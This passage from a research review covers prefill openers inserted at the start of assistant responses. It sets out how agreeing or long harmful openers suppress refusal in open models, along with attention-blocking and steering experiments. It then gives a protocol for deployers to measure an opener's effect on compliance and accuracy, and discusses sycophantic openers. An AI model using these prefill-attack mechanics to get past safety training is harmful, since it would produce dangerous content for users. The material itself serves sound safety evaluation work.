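The model detected harm in the requests it complied with. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a harmfulness probe gave these requests an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests the model refused without the opener and 0.055 for harmless ones. The opener can't change these scores, but they rule out weak detection of harm as the reason for compliance. With a milder opener, the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29, and the probe score somewhat predicted which ones it refused. A strong opener therefore seems to override a harmfulness signal that otherwise influences refusal.

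Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm signal to the hidden states during the response. In an early test, replacing the hidden state at the start of the response restored refusal to 100% whether the replacement was the average from harmful requests or from harmless ones, so the intervention had merely broken the continuation. In a test with a stricter control, adding only the direction associated with harm restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size.

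Kwon added the signal to different parts of a stretch made up of the opener and the next 18 tokens. Adding it to the first half, which covers the opener and roughly seven tokens after it, restored refusal to 42%, about the same as adding it to the whole stretch (41%). Refusal reached only 6% when the signal was added to the second half, even at double strength, and 9% when it was added to a single token at the start of the response. When Kwon skipped the opener and added the signal only to generated tokens, refusal stayed at or below 3%. The signal therefore has to be added at the opener's positions, and adding it to the next few tokens as well strengthens the effect. The experiment did not test later parts of a long answer.

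Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes a hidden state. In his most informative experiment, Kwon blocked the first nine generated tokens from attending to the opener. As a control, he blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the input. In the safety-trained 1.5B model, blocking attention to the opener raised refusal from 3% to 24%, while refusal in the control was 1%. Blocking attention later in the response had almost no effect.

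That could mean that the opener had been suppressing a safety mechanism, which sprang back once the link was cut. Kwon therefore repeated the experiment on base models, which have had no safety training and so have no such mechanism to suppress. The share of answers with harmful content changed in much the same way:

| Model | With opener | Attention to opener blocked | Equal attention blocked elsewhere |
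|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety-trained | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Like the safety-trained model, the base models stop producing harmful content when the opener is hidden from them. Most of the opener's effect therefore comes from ordinary text continuation. In another test with harmful requests, the usual agreeing opener led to harmful instructions 47% of the time, while an agreeing opener that promised a poem led to none. Agreement alone isn't enough to produce harmful instructions, because the model continues whatever the opener has begun.

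When blocking attention lowered the probability of the compliant continuation, about eight times as much of that lost probability went to refusal tokens in the safety-trained model as in the base model. Kwon could not tell whether this reflects an active safety mechanism or only a default tendency to refuse when nothing else influences the response.

These experiments are unusually well controlled, but they have limits. Blocking attention restored refusal in only a quarter of cases, so the opener must also act in other ways. The rise in refusal did not clearly replicate on the safety-trained 7B model, and Kwon ran the full set of tests on only two models, both with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

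### The fading refusal signal

Yang and colleagues measured the signals at each token of the opener, whereas Kwon's probe covers a single position. They started with lists of words associated with refusal ("sorry", "cannot") and with harm ("illegal", "dangerous"). They used a technique called the Jacobian lens to find the directions in each layer's hidden states that make such words more likely later in the text. They then scored each hidden state along these directions, on a scale where 0 is the average for harmless conversations.

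Both signals weakened as the model read a harmful opener. By the end of the opener, the refusal signal had dropped to the level of harmless conversations, while the harmfulness signal was still above that level and remained detectable as the model continued writing. Yang and colleagues call this pattern refusal-state erosion. The refusal signal during the response was stronger when an attack failed than when it succeeded.

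This fits Kwon's finding that models comply with requests they represent as harmful, and it adds a time course. It is less clear whether the fading causes the compliance. Kwon tracked a similar measure, and a harmless opener that cheerfully promised a fun fact lowered it even more than the harmful opener did. A hidden state partly reflects the token at its own position, so after a few agreeing words a model may score low on refusal because refusing words are unlikely to come next. Yang and colleagues brought refusals back by restoring the signal, which is causal evidence, but on Gemma 4, random directions worked nearly as well.

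Models that reason before answering show something similar even when no opener is supplied. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. The two kinds had partly similar refusal signals while reading a harmful request, but the signal in the reasoning models dropped sharply at the first generated token. Nearly all of the reasoning models' responses began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even the ones that ended in refusal.

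Fixing a single safety-related word as the opener cut harmful output from 37.4% to 4.5% on the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the 7B model. Openers of up to eight tokens did no better on the whole. One token at the right place can evidently matter a great deal. The drop in the signal is a weaker explanation than it looks, though, because the 7B model gave more harmful output than the 8B model despite a much smaller measured drop. (It was distilled from a mathematics model, so the chat model in that comparison is not its closest relative.)

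### Is the opening special?

Qi and colleagues locate the weakness at the start of the response and recommend deeper safety training. Lyu and colleagues see the start as only one place where a model can begin to follow harmful text. They found that such text can also divert several safety-trained models later in a response, even after a refusal has begun.

The two views are compatible. When no text is inserted, a model's first few words usually settle whether it refuses, and safety training has its largest effect there. But if a response stays on course because the model is just continuing the text so far, as Kwon's base-model experiment suggests, then inserted text can change its course at any point. Kwon's finding that the second half of the response hardly matters doesn't contradict this, because it concerns repairing a response that an opener has already diverted.

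Some of the apparent effect of position may come from the assistant header. Zhang and colleagues found that reinserting the header's tokens in the middle of a harmful response often makes a model refuse, even hundreds of tokens in. Refusal training always places the refusal right after the header, so the model may have learned to associate refusal with the header more than with the first position.

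Diffusion language models allow another check because they don't have to write from left to right. They fill in a response over a series of steps and can settle tokens at many positions early on. According to *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), the tokens settled in the earliest steps have the most influence on whether the response is safe, and this influence declines with each later step. Tokens at the leading positions also have a strong effect. So part of the opening's influence comes from being settled first, and that effect would persist if models wrote in a different order.

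Developers can also move the decision ahead of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to first write an explicit assessment of the request and a decision. Overwriting that decision could make the reply safer or less safe, although the training also made the reply itself more resistant. Much of the refusing phrase's influence had moved to the stated decision, so an opener containing a false decision could still do damage.

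## Measuring what an opener does to compliance

Researchers usually choose openers that are likely to produce harmful answers, so a deployer who finds "Sure, let me look into that" at the start of every response can't infer its effect from the researchers' results. The deployer has to measure it on the model and host that the product uses. This is a fairly small test, requiring 1,600 responses for 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones with four versions of each.

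### Four versions of each request

The tester sends every request four times with the same settings and changes only the text after the assistant header:

| Version | Start of the response | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No opener | Nothing | Gives the baseline |
| Production opener | The text that the product inserts | Gives the effect in question |
| Neutral opener | Text of equal length that neither agrees nor refuses | Shows how much any inserted text would change |
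| Refusing opener | A short refusal | Shows how far an opener can lower compliance |

The harmful requests can come from HEx-PHI or StrongREJECT, and the harmless ones from XSTest or OKTest. The test needs both kinds because an agreeing opener meant to reduce over-refusal should ideally raise compliance only on the harmless requests. If compliance rises on both, the deployer has to decide whether refusing fewer harmless requests justifies complying with more harmful ones.

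The neutral opener is the hardest to write. An opener that introduces a poem neither refuses nor agrees to anything harmful, but in Kwon's experiment it drew the model away from the harmful request altogether. An opener like "This is a reply to your message" is safer because it doesn't indicate what will follow. Even meaningless text can have some effect. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) describes a search for neutral phrases that would change a model's answers when placed before logic problems. The best phrases changed up to 12.5% of answers on the problems used to select them and none on new problems. A tester should therefore fix two or three neutral openers in advance.

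Testing a reworded version of the production opener is also worthwhile if the deployer expects to edit it later. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), researchers added a claim of legal authority before each request, then reworded the claim at the same length and in the same style. Llama refused almost the same number of requests with either wording. Refusals by another open model, Apertus, rose from 34 to 57 out of 200 in one comparison. Both wordings raised refusals above the baseline, so the direction of the effect was more stable than its size. The claims were added to the prompt rather than the response, so openers may be more or less sensitive to wording.

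The tester also needs to vary the opener's length, and can do this by cutting the production opener after one token, after five and so on, and pairing each version with a neutral opener of the same length. Qi and colleagues found that most of the damage to Llama 2 came from the first five harmful tokens, but their longer openers also contained more of the harmful answer, so length and content changed together. Only neutral openers of matching length can separate the two effects.

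The tester should first run the half-sentence check described earlier, because many models and hosts fail it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 75 combinations of model and provider on three unfinished assistant messages each, and only 23 continued all three properly. If a host discards the opener, the measured effect will be near zero, just as it would be for a robust model.

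Reasoning can also spoil the comparison. An opener in the answer may close the reasoning block, so that only the version without an opener reasons. The tester then needs a second baseline with reasoning off. The production opener's difference from the normal baseline is the total change that users experience, and its difference from the second baseline is the effect of the words alone.

### The size of the effect

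Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, study a way of training models to behave the same with and without misleading context. They define the effect of an opener s on a request x as

effect = P(comply | x, s) − P(comply | x).

They call this measure the prefill attack rate and apply it to harmful requests, where lower is better. The same subtraction works for harmless requests, where a positive result means less over-refusal.

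The difference should always appear beside the compliance rates with and without the opener, because the rate without it limits how large the difference can be. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of a difficult set of harmful requests without any opener. An opener could have added at most 13.1 percentage points, so a small effect would not have meant that the model was safe.

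### Choosing a judge

Phrase matching is a poor way to measure compliance in this test. If it searches the whole response, it counts a refusing opener as a refusal even when the model goes on to help. Searching only the text generated after the opener fixes that but still misses partial compliance. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, defines partial compliance as general information that the user can't act on, given without any refusal phrase. A model may well answer this way after an agreeing opener, since a stock refusal would contradict the opener. Phrase matching would count the vague answer as compliance and overstate the opener's effect.

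A language model that judges responses with a graded rubric measures compliance better. The rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has four grades for how much of the request a response fulfils: none, an alternative the assistant chose, part, or all. The judge also records whether the response began to give the requested substance before declining. A bare "Sure" doesn't count, so an agreeing opener earns no credit for compliance on its own.

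The tester still has to turn the grades into a yes or no. For harmful requests, it makes sense to count partial answers as compliance, since even a partial answer can be dangerous. For harmless requests, only a full answer should count. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) follows the second rule, using a judge that separates genuine compliance with harmless requests from partial refusals and overcautious answers. The judge's agreement with human labels gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

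A classifier that detects harmful content can't measure compliance with harmless requests, because a helpful answer and a refusal are both harmless. The judge in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) avoids this problem by rating whether the model answered the question on a scale from 0 to 100, regardless of the answer's quality or morality.

Published tests measure compliance quite differently. Gautam and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label each response with one word, refused or complied, so partial answers had to be counted as one or the other. Ri and colleagues used four classifiers and, when they needed a single label, counted a response as a refusal if at least three classifiers labeled it as one. This limits the influence of any one classifier, but it counts a two-to-two tie as compliance.

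The judge should see the request, the opener and the continuation, with the opener clearly marked, but grade only the continuation. Otherwise, harmful text in the opener could make a response look harmful even if the model then refused. The tester should also label a sample of responses from each version by hand, because a judging error that occurs only when an opener is present biases the measured effect.

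### A worked example

Suppose a deployer tests an agreeing opener on 200 harmful requests, with one response per version. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The model complies with 10 requests without the opener and 50 with it:

| | Complies with opener | Refuses with opener | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies without opener | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Refuses without opener | 43 | 147 | 190 |
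| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Each request gets a score d, which is +1 if the opener switched the model to compliance, −1 if it switched the model to refusal and 0 if nothing changed. The effect is the average score:

(43 − 3) / 200 = 0.20, or 20 points.

The variance of d is the average of its squares minus the square of its average. Since 46 requests changed either way, that is 46/200 − 0.20² = 0.19. The standard error is √(0.19/200) ≈ 0.031, and the 95% interval is

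0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.031, or about 14 to 26 points.

Treating the two sets of responses as separate samples would give a slightly wider interval, about 13 to 27. The paired calculation is right because both versions use the same requests, so differences in difficulty between requests largely cancel. Pairing also identifies the 43 requests that switched, which the deployer should read.

To test whether the opener has any effect, the tester can ignore the 154 requests whose outcomes did not change. If the opener did nothing, each of the 46 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 43 to 3 would occur about five times in ten billion.

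Suppose that compliance on 200 harmless requests also rises, from 170 to 184, with 18 requests switching to compliance and 4 switching back. The same calculation gives an effect of 7 points, with an interval of about 2.5 to 11.5. The opener reduces over-refusal, but it raises compliance with harmful requests by 20 points, nearly three times as much. If a neutral opener raised the number of harmful requests the model complied with only from 10 to 14, then 2 of those 20 points would come from having an opener at all and the other 18 from the wording of the production opener.

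One response per request is a noisy measure when the model only sometimes refuses. With several responses per request, d becomes the share of compliant responses with the opener minus the share without it. The standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √200. Counting every response as a separate observation would make the interval too narrow, because responses to the same request resemble each other.

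### What published tests have found

The largest measured effects come from long harmful openers. Zhang and colleagues deliberately misaligned a model, had it write long harmful answers, and used the first part of those answers as openers. This test produced the drops in refusal described earlier, after 25 tokens in several open models and after 100 in Claude Sonnet 4. With 500-token openers, Google's Gemma 2 9B refused only 1.3% of the HEx-PHI requests, 0.4% of AdvBench and none of StrongREJECT.

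If every response without a refusal counts as compliance, the drop in refusals after 25 tokens means compliance rose by about 90 points. That probably overstates the increase in useful harmful output, because the scoring missed refusals that began after 50 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless requests, but without openers and only to check whether their defence caused over-refusal, so their results can't show whether an opener has any benefit.

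Gautam and colleagues found smaller effects using a language model to judge compliance. On 50 pairs, each a harmful request and an opener, compliance rose by 52 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 for Gemma 3 27B. Another of their tables lists 52 points for Gemma, which may reflect a different set of requests. If each pair got one response, the sampling error is at least plus or minus 13 points, so the results don't establish that one model is more vulnerable than the other.

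Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested over 20 prefill attack strategies in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They found that the attacks worked consistently against all the major open-weight models of the time, although some large reasoning models partly resisted generic openers.

Results on newer proprietary models are scarce. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most of its alignment measures but became slightly more susceptible to prefills, so better alignment overall doesn't guarantee more resistance to prefills. Outside researchers can't easily check this result because the public API now rejects partial openers. For small open models, the best recent evidence is still the *J-Anchor* results on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

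### Whether reasoning undoes the opener

A model that reasons before it answers can reconsider after an agreeing opener, if the opener leaves the reasoning block open. Ri and colleagues measured how much reasoning changes decisions to refuse or comply, though they didn't directly test whether it lets a model reconsider after such an opener. They gave four open reasoning models several thousand harmful and harmless requests, collected 32 responses per request with reasoning on and 32 with it off, and labelled each request by whether most responses refused or complied.

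Between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same label, depending on the model and the kind of request. Where labels changed, reasoning tended to make three of the models comply more and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. None of the four models improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

In another experiment, Ri and colleagues cut each reasoning text short at various points and generated eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among those answers, 4q(1 − q) measures how much the answers disagree. It is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split.

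This suggests that an opener at the start of the reasoning block would have a lasting effect, but the early text in this experiment was the model's own. A probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted the final decision with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, so the model was often leaning towards refusal or compliance before it had written anything. The first 20% of the reasoning may therefore reflect that leaning more than cause it. An inserted opener can contradict the leaning, and the experiment doesn't show which would affect the decision more.

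The figure of 70% to 97% also covers all requests, including the many that the model consistently accepts or consistently refuses. The relevant requests are those that an opener has switched from refusal to compliance. These may be closer to the borderline, where reasoning is more likely to change the result.

Ri and colleagues did test one real opener, a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning block. It works in the opposite direction to an agreeing opener, and it shows whether inserted text survives the reasoning that follows:

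| Model | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

Reasoning clearly didn't undo this opener's effect on the first three models in the table. On GPT-OSS-20B the effect was small for both kinds of request. On Phi-4-Reasoning the reminder reduced compliance with harmful requests by 15 points and with harmless requests by 33, so testing only harmful requests would have made it look like a plain improvement.

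A deployer can test whether reasoning removes a particular opener's effect by measuring the effect with reasoning on and again with it off, keeping the opener inside the reasoning block when reasoning is on. If the effect is 20 points with reasoning off and 15 with it on, reasoning has removed a quarter of it. Given these results, it would be unwise to assume without testing that reasoning will remove the effect.

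### Ordinary openers

Researchers know much less about openers that thank the user, greet them or restate the question than about the agreeing phrases that Kwon tested. The studies above don't test such openers on both harmful and harmless requests, and researchers have little reason to choose them for an attack. These openers might have almost no effect, but there are reasons to check.

Formatting can suppress refusal without expressing any agreement. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked Llama 3.1 8B each question ten times without the answer options, and once in the original form with an instruction to answer with a letter. Llama almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions it had refused in most of the open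 runs, and it answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest. The instruction to give a letter was mainly responsible for this, whether it came from the system prompt or the user.

Some openers set the format of a response, as an instruction can. A deployer might prefill "The answer is (" to get a single letter, or an opening brace to get JSON. If the model responds to these openers as it does to the instruction, they will reduce refusals even though nobody meant them to. They also make bad neutral controls, because the format may have its own effect.

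Another reason applies to deployers who train models on their own transcripts. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on safety examples with differently structured responses, and found that formulaic prefaces can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues in a request, even if the prefaces contain no words of refusal. This result is about training, so it doesn't predict what the same preface would do as an opener. But if every transcript in the training data begins with the product's polite opener, the new model may refuse more harmless requests than before.

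A polite opener's effect may also be too small for a test of 200 harmful requests to detect. Suppose that with the opener, the model complies with 10 requests it had refused without it, and refuses 6 it had complied with. Compliance rises by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 6, so the opener might not increase harmful compliance at all or might increase it by several points. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 760 requests if responses changed at the same rates. That is more than AdvBench, HEx-PHI or StrongREJECT contains, so the tester would have to combine test sets and remove duplicates.

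## Measuring what an opener does to accuracy

An opener can also change whether a model answers a harmless question correctly. It may set the format of the answer, change how much the model reasons first, or commit the model to a particular answer. A single accuracy figure combines these effects, and one can raise accuracy while another lowers it. Testers can reuse the paired comparison from the compliance test with questions whose answers they know, but they need a separate check for each effect.

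### Fixing the format

Multiple-choice tests show how much format can matter. Testers often score them by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of its response, and taking the most likely letter as its answer. This works badly when the model is likely to start with something else. If the likely response is "The correct answer is C", most of the probability goes to "The", and the little left for the four letters may be a poor guide to the answer. "A" can also get a high probability just because it begins a sentence like "A possible answer could be C".

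In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) began each response with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the next position. They tested eight open models on 14 question sets. Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B).

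They also tried a version with no opener, in which the prompt asked for one of the options and nothing else. For Gemma-2-9B the results were:

| Questions | No help | Instruction in the prompt | Opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 sets | 49.9% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| SciQ (science) | 31.8% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 38.6% | 81.2% | 96.6% |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 27.8% | 27.8% | 34.0% |

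The instruction alone produced 23.1 of the 25.9 points, and it contains no facts about science, so Gemma-2-9B could evidently already answer the SciQ questions. Without help, it began its responses with "The", so the scoring method was ranking four letters that the model was not going to write next. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from better answer extraction.

The other 2.7 points are harder to attribute. Much of the difference comes from ARC-Easy, where extraction is again the most likely explanation. The mathematics results are odder, with Microsoft's Phi-4 scoring 25.0% on MathQA without help, 24.9% with the instruction and 45.0% with the opener. The opener may have helped by giving the model a dozen more token positions to compute over before it chose a letter, but the experiment doesn't test this.

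The opener doesn't seem to add knowledge. Cappelletti and colleagues also let the models answer in their own words, and used Llama 3.1 70B to identify the option each response chose. These free answers were about as accurate as answers with the opener on most question sets, and noticeably more accurate on MathQA and the harder ARC questions. So with the opener, a model mostly gives the answer it would have given anyway, but misses some answers that need working out.

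The opener was more reliable than the instruction, which lowered average accuracy on four of the eight models. But the opener also lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy on a set of moral dilemmas, from 77.5% to 64.3%. Ten different wordings of the opener averaged 70.4%, still below the score without one.

A deployer whose program accepts only a letter as the first token can split the measured accuracy into two factors:

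accuracy = P(valid) × P(correct | valid).

For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, 9.5% of first tokens were valid without the opener and 6.4% were correct. With the opener, 99.3% were valid and 64.0% were correct. Measured accuracy rose tenfold, while the share of valid answers that were correct went from 67% to 64%. (The two shares cover different questions, so the small drop doesn't mean that the opener did any harm.)

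The equivalent check for longer answers is to grade every response twice, once with the product's own parser and once with a judge who accepts the right answer wherever it appears. If the opener raises only the parser's score, it has improved the answers' format but not their accuracy.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried nearly the same opener on open-ended factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy changed by +0.8, +0.7 and −0.7 points on three question sets, which amounts to no effect. The opener had very little to fix, because their judge accepted a correct answer in any wording and their prompt already asked for a bare answer and gave five examples.

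### Changing how much the model reasons

An opener can make a model skip its reasoning block, and how much this lowers accuracy depends on the task and on how many tokens the model may use. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, gave a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 a dummy reasoning block containing one sentence, which stated that the thinking was finished. The model then wrote its solution in the visible answer, where it could still work step by step.

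With no limit on length, the dummy block cut token use by a factor of 2.0 to 5.1. Accuracy stayed about the same on two sets of theorem-proving problems, but normal reasoning was more accurate on a single attempt on the mathematics and coding sets.

Ma and colleagues then compared the two versions under equal token limits. When a response reached the limit, they closed the reasoning block if it was still open and added the words "Final Answer:", which forced the model to answer immediately. With a 700-token limit, accuracy on problems from a 2023 mathematics competition was 51.3% with the dummy block and 28.9% with normal reasoning.

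That is an advantage for a product with a tight token limit, but it comes partly from the cutoff itself. A model still searching at token 700 has to guess, while a model that started on its solution immediately may have finished. With about 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning was more accurate on a single attempt.

The dummy block did better when the model could try more than once. Ma and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n generated answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

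pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of four, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 0.5. Even at the larger budgets, the dummy block was ahead from k = 2 onwards. This helps a product that can check answers automatically, for example with a proof checker. A product that shows users a single unchecked answer should go by pass@1.

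An opener can also shorten a model's reasoning without closing the reasoning block. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, noticed that the shortest reasoning texts from a small R1 model usually began with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". When they forced the reasoning to begin with "To", token use fell by a factor of 5.4 on a 7B model and 3.3 on a 32B model, but the models kept only 60% and 68% of their original accuracy on hard problems, respectively. At those rates, a model that used to solve half of the problems would now solve about a third.

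The first word might work only by leading to different early text. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, tested this on school mathematics problems by taking reasoning that had begun with "Okay" or "Alright", changing that one word and keeping the next 199 tokens as they were. The model then continued from the edited text:

| Model | Remaining tokens, original → "To" | Accuracy, original → "To" |
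|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1,461 → 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 1,019 → 483 | 94.8% → 93.7% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 1,348 → 683 | 89.0% → 86.6% |

Conversely, replacing a short-reasoning word with "Okay" lengthened the rest of the reasoning and raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the effect doesn't depend on the early text alone. Liu and colleagues also blocked later tokens from attending to the first word at the few positions where it most affected the model's predictions, which shrank the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%. Kwon found a similar direct link between later tokens and an agreeing opener.

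The accuracy losses in the table are much smaller than those Lin and colleagues found. The problems were easier, and the model had written 200 tokens of careful reasoning before the change took effect. A deployer can't assume either figure will hold for a new task.

To test this effect, a deployer should record the number of reasoning tokens as well as accuracy, then rerun the version without the opener with its reasoning limited to the same number of tokens. If the two versions are then equally accurate, the opener probably lowers accuracy by reducing the amount of reasoning. If the version with the opener is still less accurate, the opener is also causing some other problem, such as making the model commit to an answer too early.

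### The same model on different hosts

A host that changes a model's chat template may add or remove an opener without telling its customers, and this can change the model's accuracy. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a developer's test of two templates for a reasoning model that also reads images. With an opening reasoning tag after the assistant header, the model scored 76.0% on MMMU, a test with questions about images. Without the tag, it answered directly and scored 68.9%.

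Published accuracy comparisons between hosts that serve the same open model with different templates are hard to find. *DiFR* (2025) comes closest. It audited several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, measuring how far each host's output differed from that of a reference copy of the model, and found large differences. These could have come from degraded service, such as heavy compression of the weights, or from a harmless difference, such as another template. The audit did not separate these causes or measure accuracy.

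Simply comparing two hosts wouldn't isolate an opener's effect on accuracy either, because the software that runs the model also affects accuracy. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on six software packages, with the same weights, hardware and chat template each time. A 7B model distilled from R1 solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on Hugging Face's library and 61.9% on Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. For Qwen3 30B, the highest and lowest scores on the same problems differed by only 0.09 points.

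A deployer who suspects a template should test both templates on the same host and software. If the host accepts raw text, the deployer can apply each template before sending the request, as Pape and colleagues did to keep the template constant.

### Committing the model to an answer

Concern about early commitment goes back to Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime or whether a series of flights connects two cities. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, before it had written any working. It was right on only 16.6% of the questions, and it went on to justify its wrong answers with false claims. In one case it answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9,685.)

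When the researchers put these false claims to GPT-4 in a new conversation, it recognised 87% of them as wrong. They concluded that the model had produced the claims to stay consistent with its first word, and called this snowballing. The 87% may somewhat overstate GPT-4's ability to spot the errors, since a model inclined to answer "no" would also do well at rejecting false claims. The 16.6% is also hard to interpret, because each of the three question sets had the same correct answer throughout, so a general lean towards the other answer would have caused many errors.

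Asking the models to think step by step removed all errors on one set and reduced the error rates on the other two to at most 10% and 30%. This is good evidence against making a model answer before it works through the problem. But it doesn't isolate the effect of committing to an answer early, because the request both delayed the answer and gave the model more room to compute. The model also chose the first word itself, so that word may have resulted from the error rather than caused it.

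Sok and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by inserting the first token of the answer themselves. On questions where the model had at least one likely alternative to the correct first token, they inserted the most likely alternative, and accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points on two Llama models. The drop was limited partly because the models sometimes reached the right name later in the response. Inserting a random token lowered accuracy more, by an average of 22.7 points across 16 models.

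The correct first token had the opposite effect, raising Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 13 to 21 points. Depending on the model, it corrected between a fifth and a half of all errors on answers longer than one token. Some of this gain comes from the hint the token gives, since anyone told that an Olympic host city begins with "P" might guess Paris.

Sok and colleagues compared the correct start with a wrong one that suited the same kind of question and that the model had rated about equally likely. Four models continued the correct start with more confidence in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the models often contained some information about the answer that they didn't use when starting from their own first token. Deployers can't use this directly to improve a product, because they would need to know the answer to choose the right token. They could take the token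 from a search result, but the model would then tend to follow the search result's mistakes too.

Sometimes a model is already likely to give a wrong answer before it writes anything. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away in order to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Turning reasoning on barely helped, with the model still recommending walking in 85% to 100% of sampled responses, depending on the system prompt.

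Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to infer which option Qwen favored just before it gave its recommendation. The second model answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, including five of the six that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated text, the same method gave "walk" only 17% of the time. If errors like this are common, removing an opener won't prevent them. But Jo tested one question on one small model, without an inserted opener, so the result doesn't establish how often models commit to an answer early.

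A low token limit can make reasoning look more accurate than it is. In Jo's first run, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning appeared to cut the rate of wrong answers to as low as 45% under one system prompt, but 31 responses had stopped in the middle of their reasoning and contained no answer to grade. The improvement disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens. Testers should count unfinished responses separately, especially when only one of the versions reasons.

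A direct way to test whether an opener commits the model to an answer is to compare openers that differ only in the answer they suggest. For a yes-or-no task, a tester can end the opener with "yes", "no" or neither, and use as many questions whose correct answer is yes as no. If accuracy rises when the suggested answer is right and falls when it is wrong, the opener is committing the model. An opener such as "The answer is" doesn't suggest a particular answer but makes the model answer before showing any working, so it is better compared with an opener that starts the working, such as "Let me work through this".

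### Openers that agree with or praise the user

Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the product starts every response with "Yes, that's right." The model might go on to defend the false claim, or it might give the correct figure anyway. Published tests of openers that agree with or praise a user who has made a false claim are hard to find, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, don't measure how a fixed opener affects accuracy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) made models agree with false claims more often by adding a vector to their hidden states. This left praise largely unchanged, and a different vector raised praise without much effect on agreement. These results are a good reason to test agreeing and praising openers separately, but they don't estimate the effect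 of either. A model's ordinary rate of sycophancy isn't much help in estimating these effects, because it measures how often the model agrees when it is free to disagree.

Existing data would make the test fairly easy to build. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pairs true and false versions of a user's claim with the same agreeing reply to make labelled examples for training probes. It keeps only facts that a model judges correctly, so that agreement with a false claim can't simply come from ignorance. A deployer could turn these replies into openers, let the model continue, and compare the results with those from a praising opener, a neutral opener and no opener.

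The tester should report accuracy on true and false user claims separately. An agreeing opener may help when the user is right, and a combined average could hide the harm when the user is wrong. The judge should grade the model's final answer and also mark any response that contradicts its own opener. If the user gave a different figure, "Yes, that's right. 18 − 12 is 6" contains the correct answer but could easily mislead them.

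### When format improves and correctness falls

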